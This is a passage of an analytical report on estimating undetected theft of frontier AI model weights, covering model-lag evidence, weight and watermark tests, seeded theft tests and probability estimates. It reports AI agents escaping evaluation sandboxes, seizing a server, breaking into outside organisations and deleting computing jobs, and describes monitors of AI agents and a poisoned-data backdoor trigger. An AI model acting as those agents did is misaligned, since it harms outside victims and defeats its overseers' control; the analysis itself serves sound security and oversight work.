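| Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking skills, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
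| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Either distillation or theft could produce a lag of a few months. Suppose a company needs four months to turn either a closed model's outputs or its stolen weights into a release of its own. If it starts on the day the closed model comes out, it will be about four months behind with either method. Theft would give it a shorter lag than distillation only if it got the weights before the release. Weights stolen three months before release would reduce the lag to one month.

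The most suspicious pattern would be an open-weight model that quickly matched a closed model nobody outside its developer could query. One recent case comes close. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China described an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, and has seen no attempts to distil it.

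Zhipu could have reached this level without stolen weights. Before releasing GLM 5.3, it built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws and collected another leading American model's solutions, according to Anthropic. If an estimator gives Zhipu a 50% chance of reaching this level without stolen weights and a 70% chance with them, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, which would raise a 5% prior probability that Zhipu held Mythos Preview's weights to about 7%.

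The steady lag also has more than one possible explanation. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models consistently a few months behind, whereas distillation would do so naturally. But companies can follow a leader without copying its outputs or its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread through gossip, job moves and attempts to work out a rival's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. A constant shortage of chips could also keep the lag steady.

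Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, similarly thinks that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation, including real innovation by Chinese researchers (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) gives one technical reason, which is that developers mostly use another model's outputs to get their own model started on a type of problem. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. The post was written by an employee of Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs and so has some interest in playing down their importance.

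Ergo is a useful comparison because nobody has suggested that Amazon stole its rivals' weights. If an American company can get within six months of the frontier without theft, theft isn't needed to explain why a Chinese company is six months behind. Kimi was 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo, but distillation, skill or greater effort could explain the difference.

The choice of test affects the measured lag behind the frontier as much as any plausible theft would. The lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests. That difference could hide a theft that brought a company two months closer to the frontier.

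A state that keeps its copy secret doesn't affect the lag, so the likelihood ratio of an unchanged lag is close to 1 for this kind of thief. Such a state also has little reason to sell access to the model openly. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs.

### Tests of whether one model derives from another

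Investigators who suspect that a particular model was copied can test it most reliably by comparing its weights with the original's. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they share an architecture and learned from the same text. Adapting an existing model usually changes its weights only slightly, so the copy's weights still resemble the original's.

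The investigator can also work out the false-alarm rate. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. If two models are unrelated, the units of one should therefore match those of the other no better in their original order than in a random order. The investigator shuffles one model's units 999 times and measures the similarity each time. For unrelated models, the chance that the original order gives the best match is only 1 in 1,000.

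At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer that compares 20 of its own models with 50 published ones makes 1,000 comparisons and should expect about one false alarm. It would need more shuffles and a stricter threshold. A careful thief could also reorder the units before publishing. The investigator would then have to find the best-fitting order first, and this simple calculation would no longer apply.

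Closed developers could already compare their own weights privately with those of Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek, which they can download. A match would be very strong evidence of theft. But a company could use stolen weights to generate training data and then train a new model from scratch. The new model's weights would not resemble the stolen ones, so the comparison would miss the theft.

Investigators can compare outputs as long as they can query the suspect model. They send both models the same prompts and check whether the answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. A match is weak evidence of weight theft, because distillation is also meant to make the answers alike. Relayed requests can mislead investigators too. Someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have received Claude's answers, which would have matched almost perfectly. Investigators should therefore test a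 downloaded copy whenever one exists.

The dispute over DeepSeek's R1 model illustrates how hard it is to interpret a model's outputs. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of its models. Mahmood adds that V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, often identified itself as ChatGPT. But V3 could have learned to do this from ChatGPT conversations on ordinary web pages. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* also points out that DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without starting from examples of reasoning.

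In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Even if the accusation is true, a distilled model is about as likely to call itself ChatGPT as a model run from stolen weights.

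A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a mark in advance. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a particular response to a secret phrase. A suspect model that gives the same response is probably a copy. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted response to one phrase, its chance of giving all five responses to five independent phrases is 1 in 10¹⁵. The thief may erase some marks by training the model further, but if each has a 50% chance of surviving, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. A single surviving mark is weaker evidence, since an unrelated model has about a 1 in 200 chance of matching at least one of the five.

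Secret phrases can distinguish weight theft from distillation, which ordinary comparisons of outputs can't do. A company that distils the model is very unlikely to type the phrase by chance, so the planted response should not appear in its training data. But the phrase must stay secret. Mahmood recounts that a researcher planted text in public code repositories and DeepSeek collected it as training data, which gave R1 a hidden trigger. If a developer's phrase and response leaked onto the internet, an innocent company's model could learn them in the same way. Testing a suspect model through its owner's online service also reveals the phrase to the owner, which is another reason to use a downloaded copy.

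All these tests require access to the suspect model, which a state using its copy quietly does not provide. The chance of a match after a theft is the chance of getting access multiplied by the chance that the test then detects the copy. Suppose the test detects 95% of copies and false alarms are negligible. If a company that stole weights would publish its adapted copy 80% of the time, the chance of a match is 76%, and finding no match lowers a 30% probability of theft to 9%. If investigators have only a 2% chance of getting access to a state's copy, the chance of a match is 1.9%, and finding none leaves the probability at just under 30%. Decoy files can raise an alarm inside the developer's own network, but a mark in the weights is useless until someone can query the thief's copy.

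### Defectors, intercepts and official silence

An intelligence agency might learn of a theft without the thief's cooperation by intercepting messages about running the model, finding the files on a foreign server or hearing from a defector. Suppose an agency has a 10% chance of intercepting a message that describes a particular model's weight files if a state has them, and a 0.1% chance of intercepting such a message if the state doesn't, because someone boasted or misunderstood. The likelihood ratio is 100, so one such message would raise a 30% probability of theft to 98%. Finding no message would lower the 30% only to 28%.

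An engineer at Moonshot or DeepSeek could have truthfully said "We are running Claude" about the relayed requests, so that phrase alone doesn't show that the company has the weights. A message that mentioned file names, sizes or an unreleased model would be much harder to explain innocently. Defectors can also confuse using a model with having its weights, and they may exaggerate what they know to please their new hosts. Their evidence is most valuable when it includes details that the developer can check against its own files.

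Outsiders seldom see this kind of evidence. The two House committees received classified briefings for their November report and put some of their material in a classified annex. The White House memorandum said only that the government "has information indicating" that the distillation campaigns existed. Agencies have good reasons to be vague, because publishing what they know can reveal how they learned it. They had the same reasons to be vague about the atomic spies that the Venona decrypts exposed.

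Public silence about weight theft is weak evidence against it. If an agency has a 10% chance of learning of a theft and a 20% chance of publishing what it learns, the public has only a 2% chance of hearing about the theft this way. Silence would then lower a 30% estimated probability of theft to 29.6%. The September advisory shows that American agencies are willing to name Chinese companies, but exposing distillation puts little at risk, since the developers can see the queries for themselves. If an agency revealed that a weight file had turned up on a Chinese military server, it might lose access to that server.

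Claims attributed to insiders need to be traced to their source. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. The footnote to that claim cites the 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose informants are anonymous. Mahmood also repeats the report's joke that one American developer should call itself "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work is probably being spied on. The testimony and the report therefore count as one piece of evidence. Its likelihood ratio depends on whether the insiders had seen signs of a theft or were only worried about weak security.

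People with security clearance may reasonably hold a very different estimate from the public's. Officials who have seen a convincing intercept could be almost certain of a theft, while those who know that their agency watches the relevant foreign servers closely and has found nothing could justifiably lower their estimate much further than the public can. For example, if the agency would detect 60% of thefts, finding none would lower a 30% probability to about 15%. An official could help outsiders make the same adjustment by publishing the estimated detection rate along with the statement that the agency has found no theft, though even the rate might reveal to a foreign service how closely the agency is watching it.

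## Testing whether a developer would notice a theft

For a developer, the most useful detection rate is the notice probability, n. No frontier developer is known to have published n for theft of its weights. Incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how developers notice trouble on their own systems, but a developer could measure n directly by staging harmless thefts.

### What developers noticed late in 2026

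OpenAI had several warnings before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a shared server, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after heavy use made the server unavailable, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected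 it to the agents.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest intrusion was about three months old. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

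That review missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found the same four intrusions and no others as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less severe cases, some on US government websites.

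Anthropic learned of two other incidents without searching for them. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that contractors were using an access key to reach models they had no permission to use. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. In the other case, an AI agent deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who started it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company found out only because of the deletions.

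None of these incidents was a weight theft, so they can't supply a value for n. Most of them began in test environments, and Anthropic runs its evaluations on infrastructure that has no access to its sensitive internal systems. Developers presumably watch their weight storage more closely than their test runs, so these delays may be longer than the delay after a weight theft.

In other respects, these incidents were easier to notice than a theft by spies would be. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in the four intrusions, but a spy would try to leave as little evidence as possible. Copying weights also does no damage, whereas OpenAI's agents disabled a server and the agent on Anthropic's cluster deleted jobs.

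The incidents also show that a developer can have the evidence and still fail to notice what happened. Anthropic had records of the four intrusions for months before anyone looked for them. OpenAI's staff received an alert, investigated it and correctly identified the source, but underestimated how serious it was.

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three intrusions. His reading is fair, since the review followed another company's disclosure, though nobody can know what a later routine check would have found. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. Answers to the same questions about the systems that hold weights would help in estimating n.

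### Monitoring that produces numbers

Most of the security controls that developers list publicly are meant to prevent a theft, not reveal one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten that protect its weights. Seven, including hardware login keys, lists of approved devices and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, mainly keep attackers out. The other three also help staff notice a theft: limits on the rate of outbound data, approval of each access request by a second employee, and central monitoring for unusual activity. The report gives no measured probability that any of them would reveal a theft.

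Both companies have since strengthened their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, fewer accounts have standing access to weights, and staff can see more of what happens on each machine. OpenAI is adding tools to detect unusual volumes of outbound data, tripwires based on deception, and automated programs that regularly test its controls.

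These measures would be more useful for estimating thefts if they produced figures. Five designs could do so.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for outbound data | Data that left without a known purpose | Metering every connection and explaining the traffic |
| Access records that insiders can't alter | Reads of the weights that nobody approved | A separate organisation to hold the records |
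| Decoy weight files | Attempts to open files that nobody needs | Little storage, but strict secrecy |
| Long log retention with repeated searches | Old thefts that match newly discovered signs | Storage, and staff or AI time for each search |
| Forensic reviews at random times | Traces that the developer's own staff missed | Giving outsiders access to sensitive systems |

A developer can rule out some thefts by accounting for outbound data, even if nobody notices a thief. It meters every connection out of the systems that hold weights and matches the data to known purposes, such as answers to customers or an approved transfer to another data centre. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes. If only 0.2 terabytes of outbound data have gone unexplained since the model was created, no complete copy can have left through the metered connections. If 10 terabytes are unexplained, several copies could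 have left.

Developers need very precise records of the data leaving servers that answer customers. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes per token, sends out about 4 terabytes of text daily. To keep the unexplained total below 2 terabytes over a year, the developer would have to account for all but about 0.14% of that traffic. Computers used for training need to send out much less data, so their outbound traffic should be easier to account for, especially if they block it by default.

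Such changes take a lot of staff time. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and its product teams paused most new features. That effort covered much more than outbound traffic, so metering alone should take less time.

Access records show which person or program read the weights, and when. To prevent an insider from changing these records later, the developer can immediately send each entry to a separate organisation. Each entry can also contain a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that any later change is obvious. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access, which creates another record to compare with the log. If the log shows 10,000 reads in a month and 9,990 match an approved request, the security team needs to explain the other ten.

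A record can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse did not run on traffic from its human-feedback contractors. The Next Web reports that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic therefore could not infer from the lack of warnings that there had been no misuse. A developer can look for similar gaps in its access records by making authorised reads and checking whether they appear. If 200 randomly timed reads all appear, the developer can be 95% confident that the log records at least 98.5% of such reads.

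A decoy weight file looks like a real model but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to open it deserves an investigation. Suppose an outsider finds one real model and four decoys, can't tell them apart and opens one at random. The outsider has an 80% chance of choosing a decoy. If opening a decoy triggers an alarm 95% of the time, the chance of an alert is 76%. This figure applies only to outsiders, because some employees will know which model is real.

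When a developer searches old logs, the choice of records matters as much as the method. Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion because it left out the runs where the intrusion happened. In the wider search, the first stage looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. This made the search practical, but Claude could not find anything that the first stage had discarded.

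The wider search found all four known intrusions again, which is a crude test of how well it works. Finding four out of four gives a 95% lower limit of only 47% on the share of intrusions the search would find. Even that limit is higher than the test justifies, because the people who designed the search already knew about the four intrusions.

Running the same search again adds little. If three independent searches each have a 40% chance of finding a theft, at least one will find it 78% of the time. If all three look for the same signs in the same records, the chance stays close to 40%. Another search is most worthwhile after investigators learn something new about attackers' methods.

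Independent forensic reviews should happen at random times so that staff can't prepare for them. Their frequency matters because traces of a theft disappear over time. Suppose reviews happen at random, once a year on average, and a thief spends 30 days copying the weights. If the developer keeps logs for 90 days, the chance that a review happens before the last traces disappear is 28%. Keeping logs for a year raises this to 66%. If a review finds half of the thefts for which traces remain, reviews alone would give an n of 14% with 90-day logs and 33% with one-year logs.

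Recent outside investigations give some idea of the effort a search for weight theft would take. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the events of a single week. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four intrusions initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. Both investigations concern the behaviour of AI models, and a search for weight theft would need different specialists. But they show that developers will let outsiders in to investigate.

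Giving outsiders access also creates new targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models, and that in May attackers had probed its internet-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A reviewer who held a developer's access records would be a more attractive target, so examining the records on the developer's premises would be safer.

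A developer can't simply add together the results from different designs, because several checks may miss the same thefts. It has to test the whole system to find out how well the checks work together.

### How to run a seeded test

In a seeded test, authorised testers imitate a theft by trying to copy a dummy file from the systems that hold the weights, while the developer's staff and software work as usual. The dummy has the size and format of a real model but contains random numbers, so a leaked copy would be harmless. The developer must protect the dummy in the same way as the real weights, or the test will measure only how well the developer monitors the dummy.

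The developer's own security specialists can run tests cheaply and know the systems well, but they may have the same blind spots as the colleagues who built the monitoring. An outside firm is more independent. A government agency could probably imitate foreign spies best, because it has watched them at work, though it might not want to reveal what it knows. Someone other than the testers should decide which tests the developer noticed.

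Only a few people should know about a test in advance, such as a senior executive, a lawyer and a security manager with the power to stop it. The developer may also need permission from its cloud provider. The staff who respond to alerts should know that tests take place, but not when, and should treat every alert as real. The informed group should step in only when the staff have reached a conclusion or are about to do something disruptive, such as shutting down a service.

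The responders to OpenAI's alert of 27 June knew that the suspicious activity came from an authorised evaluation, and they let it continue. If a developer runs many seeded tests, its responders could come to expect them and dismiss a real theft as another exercise. To prevent this, the testers can deposit a sealed list of the tests' dates, accounts and servers, and the developer can later check that every incident it attributed to a test is on the list.

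The developer also has to define what counts as noticing before the first test. An alert that nobody reads should not count, nor should an investigation that reaches the wrong conclusion. A strict definition would require staff to conclude, before a deadline, that somebody had copied a model. Setting several deadlines, such as one day, 30 days and one year, would show how n grows over time. The testers would have to leave their traces in place until the last deadline, so a one-year figure would take at least a year to produce.

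The realism of the tests is harder to judge. The developer could give specialists in state hacking equal numbers of records from tests and from real intrusions, with identifying details removed, and ask them to tell the two apart. If they are right only about half the time, the tests imitate the intrusions in the sample well. But those intrusions were all discovered, so the tests might still be unlike the best state operations.

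A test's realism also depends on the testers' resources. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading state institution costs up to roughly $10 million, so 20 tests at that ceiling would cost $200 million. At the $1 million ceiling for crime syndicates and insiders, 20 tests would cost $20 million.

Testers can avoid much of this cost by starting inside the network, with the access that a successful intruder would have gained. These tests measure the chance that the developer notices the copying. The chance that it notices the earlier break-in has to come from other tests. Suppose a developer notices 30% of break-ins before any copying starts, and tests show that it notices 50% of the remaining thefts. Its overall n is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%.

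### From test results to a notice probability

If a developer notices every one of k independent tests, the 95% lower limit on n is the value at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

nᵏ = 0.05, so n = 0.05^(1/k).

For 20 tests, this gives 86%. To show with the same confidence that n is at least 95%, the developer would have to notice all of 59 tests. If it missed one, it would need 93 tests.

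| Tests | Noticed | 95% lower limit on n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |

The limits assume the tests are independent. Twenty copies of the same test provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one test than of twenty, because a monitor that detects the first will probably detect the rest. Suppose the developer runs four kinds of test five times each, and results within each kind have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians would divide the number of tests by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, which leaves the equivalent of about seven independent tests. The lower limit then falls from 86% to about 64%.

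A developer that has noticed no real thefts can use n to limit the number it has missed. By the same reasoning as for the public record, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of thefts is 3/n. A share 1 − n of these would be unnoticed, so the limit on unnoticed thefts is

3(1 − n)/n.

This is 27 if n is 0.1, 3 if n is 0.5 and about 0.5 if n is 0.86. Good test results could therefore be much stronger evidence than a few more years without a public case.

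However, n has to describe the monitoring in place when the thefts might have happened, and a test in December 2026 measures only the monitoring in place that month. If n was 0.2 for two and a half years and then rose to 0.9 for the last six months, the average over the three years is 0.32, and the limit on unnoticed thefts is 6.5 rather than the 0.3 that results from using 0.9 for the whole period. To learn about earlier years, a developer could insert traces of imaginary thefts into copies of its old logs and see whether a new search finds them. This would measure how well the search works, but it could not show what staff would have noticed at the time.

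The test results also apply only to attackers who behave like the testers. Suppose the developer notices 95% of thefts by criminals, whom the testers imitate well, but 10% of thefts by the most skilled spies, whom they can't imitate. The overall n is 78% if criminals commit 80% of thefts and spies the rest, but 18.5% if spies commit 90% and criminals the rest. Running hundreds more tests of the same kind would narrow the interval around 95% but wouldn't measure how often the developer notices thefts by spies. A developer should report a separate n for each class of attacker and give none for classes it hasn't tested.

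### Published test results

The most relevant published tests come from CISA, whose "red teams" imitate attackers with the target's permission. In 2023, one team broke into a US federal agency in an unannounced simulation of a long-running state operation. CISA reported in July 2024 that the agency had failed to notice for about five months. In a 2022 test at a large critical infrastructure organisation, the defenders noticed nothing throughout, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

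Two misses in two tests are still compatible with an n as high as 78%. CISA may also prefer to publish the failures that others can learn most from, and neither organisation was an AI developer. But the tests covered staff as well as software, and the second organisation had security that CISA considered mature. The results are a good reason to doubt any developer that assumes a high n without testing it.

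Anthropic has published results for a monitor that looks for sabotage by its AI agents, not for theft of its weights. In the tests, an AI "supervisor" read records of agents' work, some of which contained harmful actions. The share it caught comes from the February risk report, and the lower limits follow from the formula above or its equivalent for tests with some misses.

| Records tested | Number | Caught | 95% lower limit |
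|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 87% |
| Simple artificial attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 92% |
| Artificial attacks supplied by other researchers | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| Real records that staff had altered by hand | 5 | 100% | 55% |

The most realistic records were the fewest, so their lower limit is the weakest. The tests also covered only the first step of a longer process. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands, and it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other AI tools removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full records.

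Each step can miss a real case. Suppose the supervisor sees half of all harmful actions and catches 91% of those, the filter keeps 80% of the actions caught, and the researcher recognises 70% of what remains. Only about 25% of harmful actions would then be detected. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on this point three days after publishing it in April, to make clear that red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring and not the full system.

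Outsiders have since tested more of the process. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. Such tests help improve the monitoring, but they can't be used to calculate n, because finding a weakness doesn't show how often it would matter.

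A developer can also replay records of a past incident to see whether its current monitors would have caught it. When Anthropic did this with the three intrusions it had first disclosed, its new real-time monitors reliably caught them. A new set of monitors that check records afterwards caught two of the three, which puts the lower confidence limit on their detection rate at 14%. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

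Such replays tend to overstate how well monitoring works, because developers build new monitors with the last incident in mind. The replays also test whether software would raise an alert, not whether staff would respond correctly, and OpenAI's staff had already misjudged one alert in June.

### What a developer could publish

An attacker would gain little from learning that a developer noticed 17 of 20 tests, but a lot from learning which three it missed. Developers could therefore publish how many tests they noticed and let outside reviewers check the details in private.

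| Safe to publish | For outside reviewers only |
|---|---|
| Number of tests and the class of attacker they imitated | Methods used in each test |
| Number noticed by each deadline | Which tests staff missed, and why |
| Who ran the tests and who scored them | Accounts and servers that the testers used |
| Share of all weight copies that the tests covered | Where the copies are |
| Minimum period covered by the logs | Gaps in the logs |

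RAND accepted that AI companies have security information they can't responsibly share, but argued that outsiders still need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. Anthropic's August risk report is an example of partial disclosure. It lists the same ten controls as the February report, with caveats on six of them redacted. It doesn't reveal which six, so attackers don't learn which controls to target. Readers learn that six controls have limitations, but without a reviewer's opinion they can't judge whether those limitations are trivial or serious.

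Casar complained about a similar gap, calling one of Anthropic's assurances about its safeguards "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. Publishing the complete logs would expose details of Anthropic's systems and of the victims, but an outside reviewer could read them in confidence and say whether they support the assurance.

The terms of a review affect how much readers can trust it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication.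 Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, but a veto still makes it harder to draw statistics from published reviews, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable results were withheld.

A developer could create the same problem by publishing only its best results. If its true n is 70% and it runs five tests every quarter, it has a 17% chance of noticing all five in any one quarter, but an 84% chance of doing so at least once in ten quarters. To prevent this, it could announce the number of tests and the deadlines in advance, and let a reviewer confirm that it has published every result.

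A low score might still attract attackers to the developer with the weakest monitoring. Delaying publication by six months would give the developer time to fix the problems and test again, while a government agency could receive the results immediately. Developers could also publish a combined figure, but this could hide one developer's very low score. If four developers each notice 19 of 20 tests and a fifth notices only 4 of 20, the combined result is still 80%.

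## Combining the evidence into an estimate

A complete estimate combines a theft rate, a public-knowledge probability and any outside signs of theft. The calculation has six steps.

1. Fix the quantity: which developers, which dates and what counts as one theft.
2. Choose a range of theft rates and give each a probability, using comparable targets and ignoring the public record.
3. Set the public-knowledge probability, p, for thefts in that period.
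4. Update the rates on the absence of public cases.
5. Update on outside signs, such as rivals' behaviour.
6. Report a range and the inputs that drive it.

The order helps prevent double counting. Someone who picks a low theft rate because nobody has confirmed a theft, and then updates on the absence of confirmed thefts, has used the same evidence twice.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. The example estimates how many times weights were stolen from five developers over three years, or 15 developer-years. One intruder's continuous access to one developer counts as one theft. The estimator considers three possible rates, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 thefts per developer-year, and treats them as equally likely.

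| Thefts per developer-year (r) | Expected thefts | Chance of no theft | Chance of no public theft if p = 0.1 | Chance of no public theft if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.7408 | 0.9704 | 0.7866 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2231 | 0.8607 | 0.3012 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.0006 | 0.4724 | 0.0025 |
| Average | 3.1 | 0.3215 | 0.7678 | 0.3634 |

Before looking at the public record, the estimator gives a 32% chance to no theft and 68% to at least one. If there was no theft, there can't be a public one. The chance of no theft, given that none is public, is therefore the average chance of no theft divided by the average chance of no public theft. With equally likely rates, this is

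P(no theft | no public theft) = Σ exp(−rT)/Σ exp(−rTp).

If p is 0.1, the probability of no theft is 0.3215/0.7678 = 0.42, so the chance of at least one theft falls only from 68% to 58%. If p is 0.8, the probability of no theft is 0.3215/0.3634 = 0.88, so the chance of at least one theft falls to 12%.

The update also changes the probabilities of the three rates, which all started at 33%. If p is 0.1, the lowest rate has a probability of 42%, the middle rate 37% and the highest 21%. If p is 0.8, the probability of the highest rate falls to 0.2%, because the 7.5 thefts expected at that rate would almost certainly have produced a public case. The expected number of undisclosed thefts is 2.0 if p is 0.1 and 0.13 if p is 0.8.

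The 58% still includes thefts that a developer has noticed and kept quiet about. Excluding them requires the probability that a developer notices a theft, n, and the probability that it discloses a theft it has noticed, d. If n is 0.2 and d is 0.5, p is 0.1 and the chance of at least one unnoticed theft is 56%. If n is 0.5 and d is 0.2, p is still 0.1, but the chance falls to 46%.

Suppose that everything outsiders have seen, including the Chinese distillation campaigns, is 0.9 times as likely if there has been an unnoticed theft as if there has not. The odds of an unnoticed theft then fall from 0.5556/0.4444 = 1.25 to 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125, and the probability falls from 56% to 53%. This step should leave out any sign that p already covers. For example, if p includes the chance that a government would indict the thieves, it already accounts for the lack of an indictment.

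An estimator could report a 53% chance of at least one unnoticed theft in 15 developer-years, assuming a tenth of thefts become public, and should add that this figure depends heavily on the three rates.

### Which input matters most

The table shows the chance of at least one theft, noticed or not, for different sets of rates.

| Rates considered | Before the public record | After, if p = 0.1 | After, if p = 0.8 |
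|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 | 68% | 58% | 12% |
| All ten times lower | 23% | 21% | 4% |
| All ten times higher | 98% | 95% | 45% |
| Lowest rate 0.002 instead of 0.02 | 60% | 49% | 7% |
| Highest rate 2 instead of 0.5 | 68% | 49% | 11% |

When p is low, the estimate depends more on the theft rates than on p. Dividing all three rates by ten lowers the estimate from 58% to 21%, whereas dividing p by ten, from 0.1 to 0.01, raises it only to 67%. At higher values, p matters much more, and the estimate falls to 29% if p is 0.5 and 12% if p is 0.8.

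Raising the highest rate from 0.5 to 2 lowers the estimate from 58% to 49%. A rate of 2 would mean 30 expected thefts, and even with p at 0.1 there would be a 95% chance that at least one was public. The absence of public cases nearly rules out that rate, so its probability moves to the two lower rates. Someone who includes an extreme rate to be cautious can therefore get a lower estimate.

For theft by spies, the chance of noticing a theft, p, is probably low, so most of the effort should go into estimating the theft rate. The developers could make the estimate depend less on that rate by improving their monitoring and sharing their private records. If all five had monitoring that would notice 90% of thefts, and none had noticed one, the chance of at least one unnoticed theft would be 6%, assuming the original theft rates.

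The example also assumes that the rate stays the same for three years. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the company's reasons for expecting it to rise. New computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, attackers' skills are improving faster than defences, and each restriction on legitimate access makes theft more attractive by comparison. If the rate doubled every year, 57% of the thefts would fall in the third year, and those thefts would have had the least time to become public. The p for the whole period would then be lower than if the rate were constant.

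### Thefts through a shared supplier

Shared suppliers undermine the formula's assumption that thefts are independent. Claude is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Anthropic's February risk report. A serious flaw in one of those clouds might expose every developer whose weights it hosts.

Anthropic's 2026 incidents also had shared causes, though none was a weight theft. The three intrusions Anthropic found in its first search all involved the test environment of one outside partner, Irregular. The contractors who reached Anthropic's models without permission got an access key through a flaw in a data-collection platform. Treating the three intrusions as independent would overstate the evidence they provide about Anthropic's other systems.

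If thieves in the example always struck all five developers together, through a shared supplier, and these campaigns were a fifth as common as the original thefts, the expected number of thefts would still be 3.1. But the chance of at least one theft, before looking at the public record, would fall from 68% to 36%.

How much the public record lowers the estimate depends on how campaigns become public. If a whole campaign has a single 10% chance of becoming public, the 36% estimate falls to 33%. If each of the five thefts has its own 10% chance and any one of them exposes the rest, a campaign has a 41% chance of becoming public, and the estimate falls to 21%.

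| Version of the example | Chance of at least one theft | Expected undisclosed thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent thefts | 58% | 2.0 |
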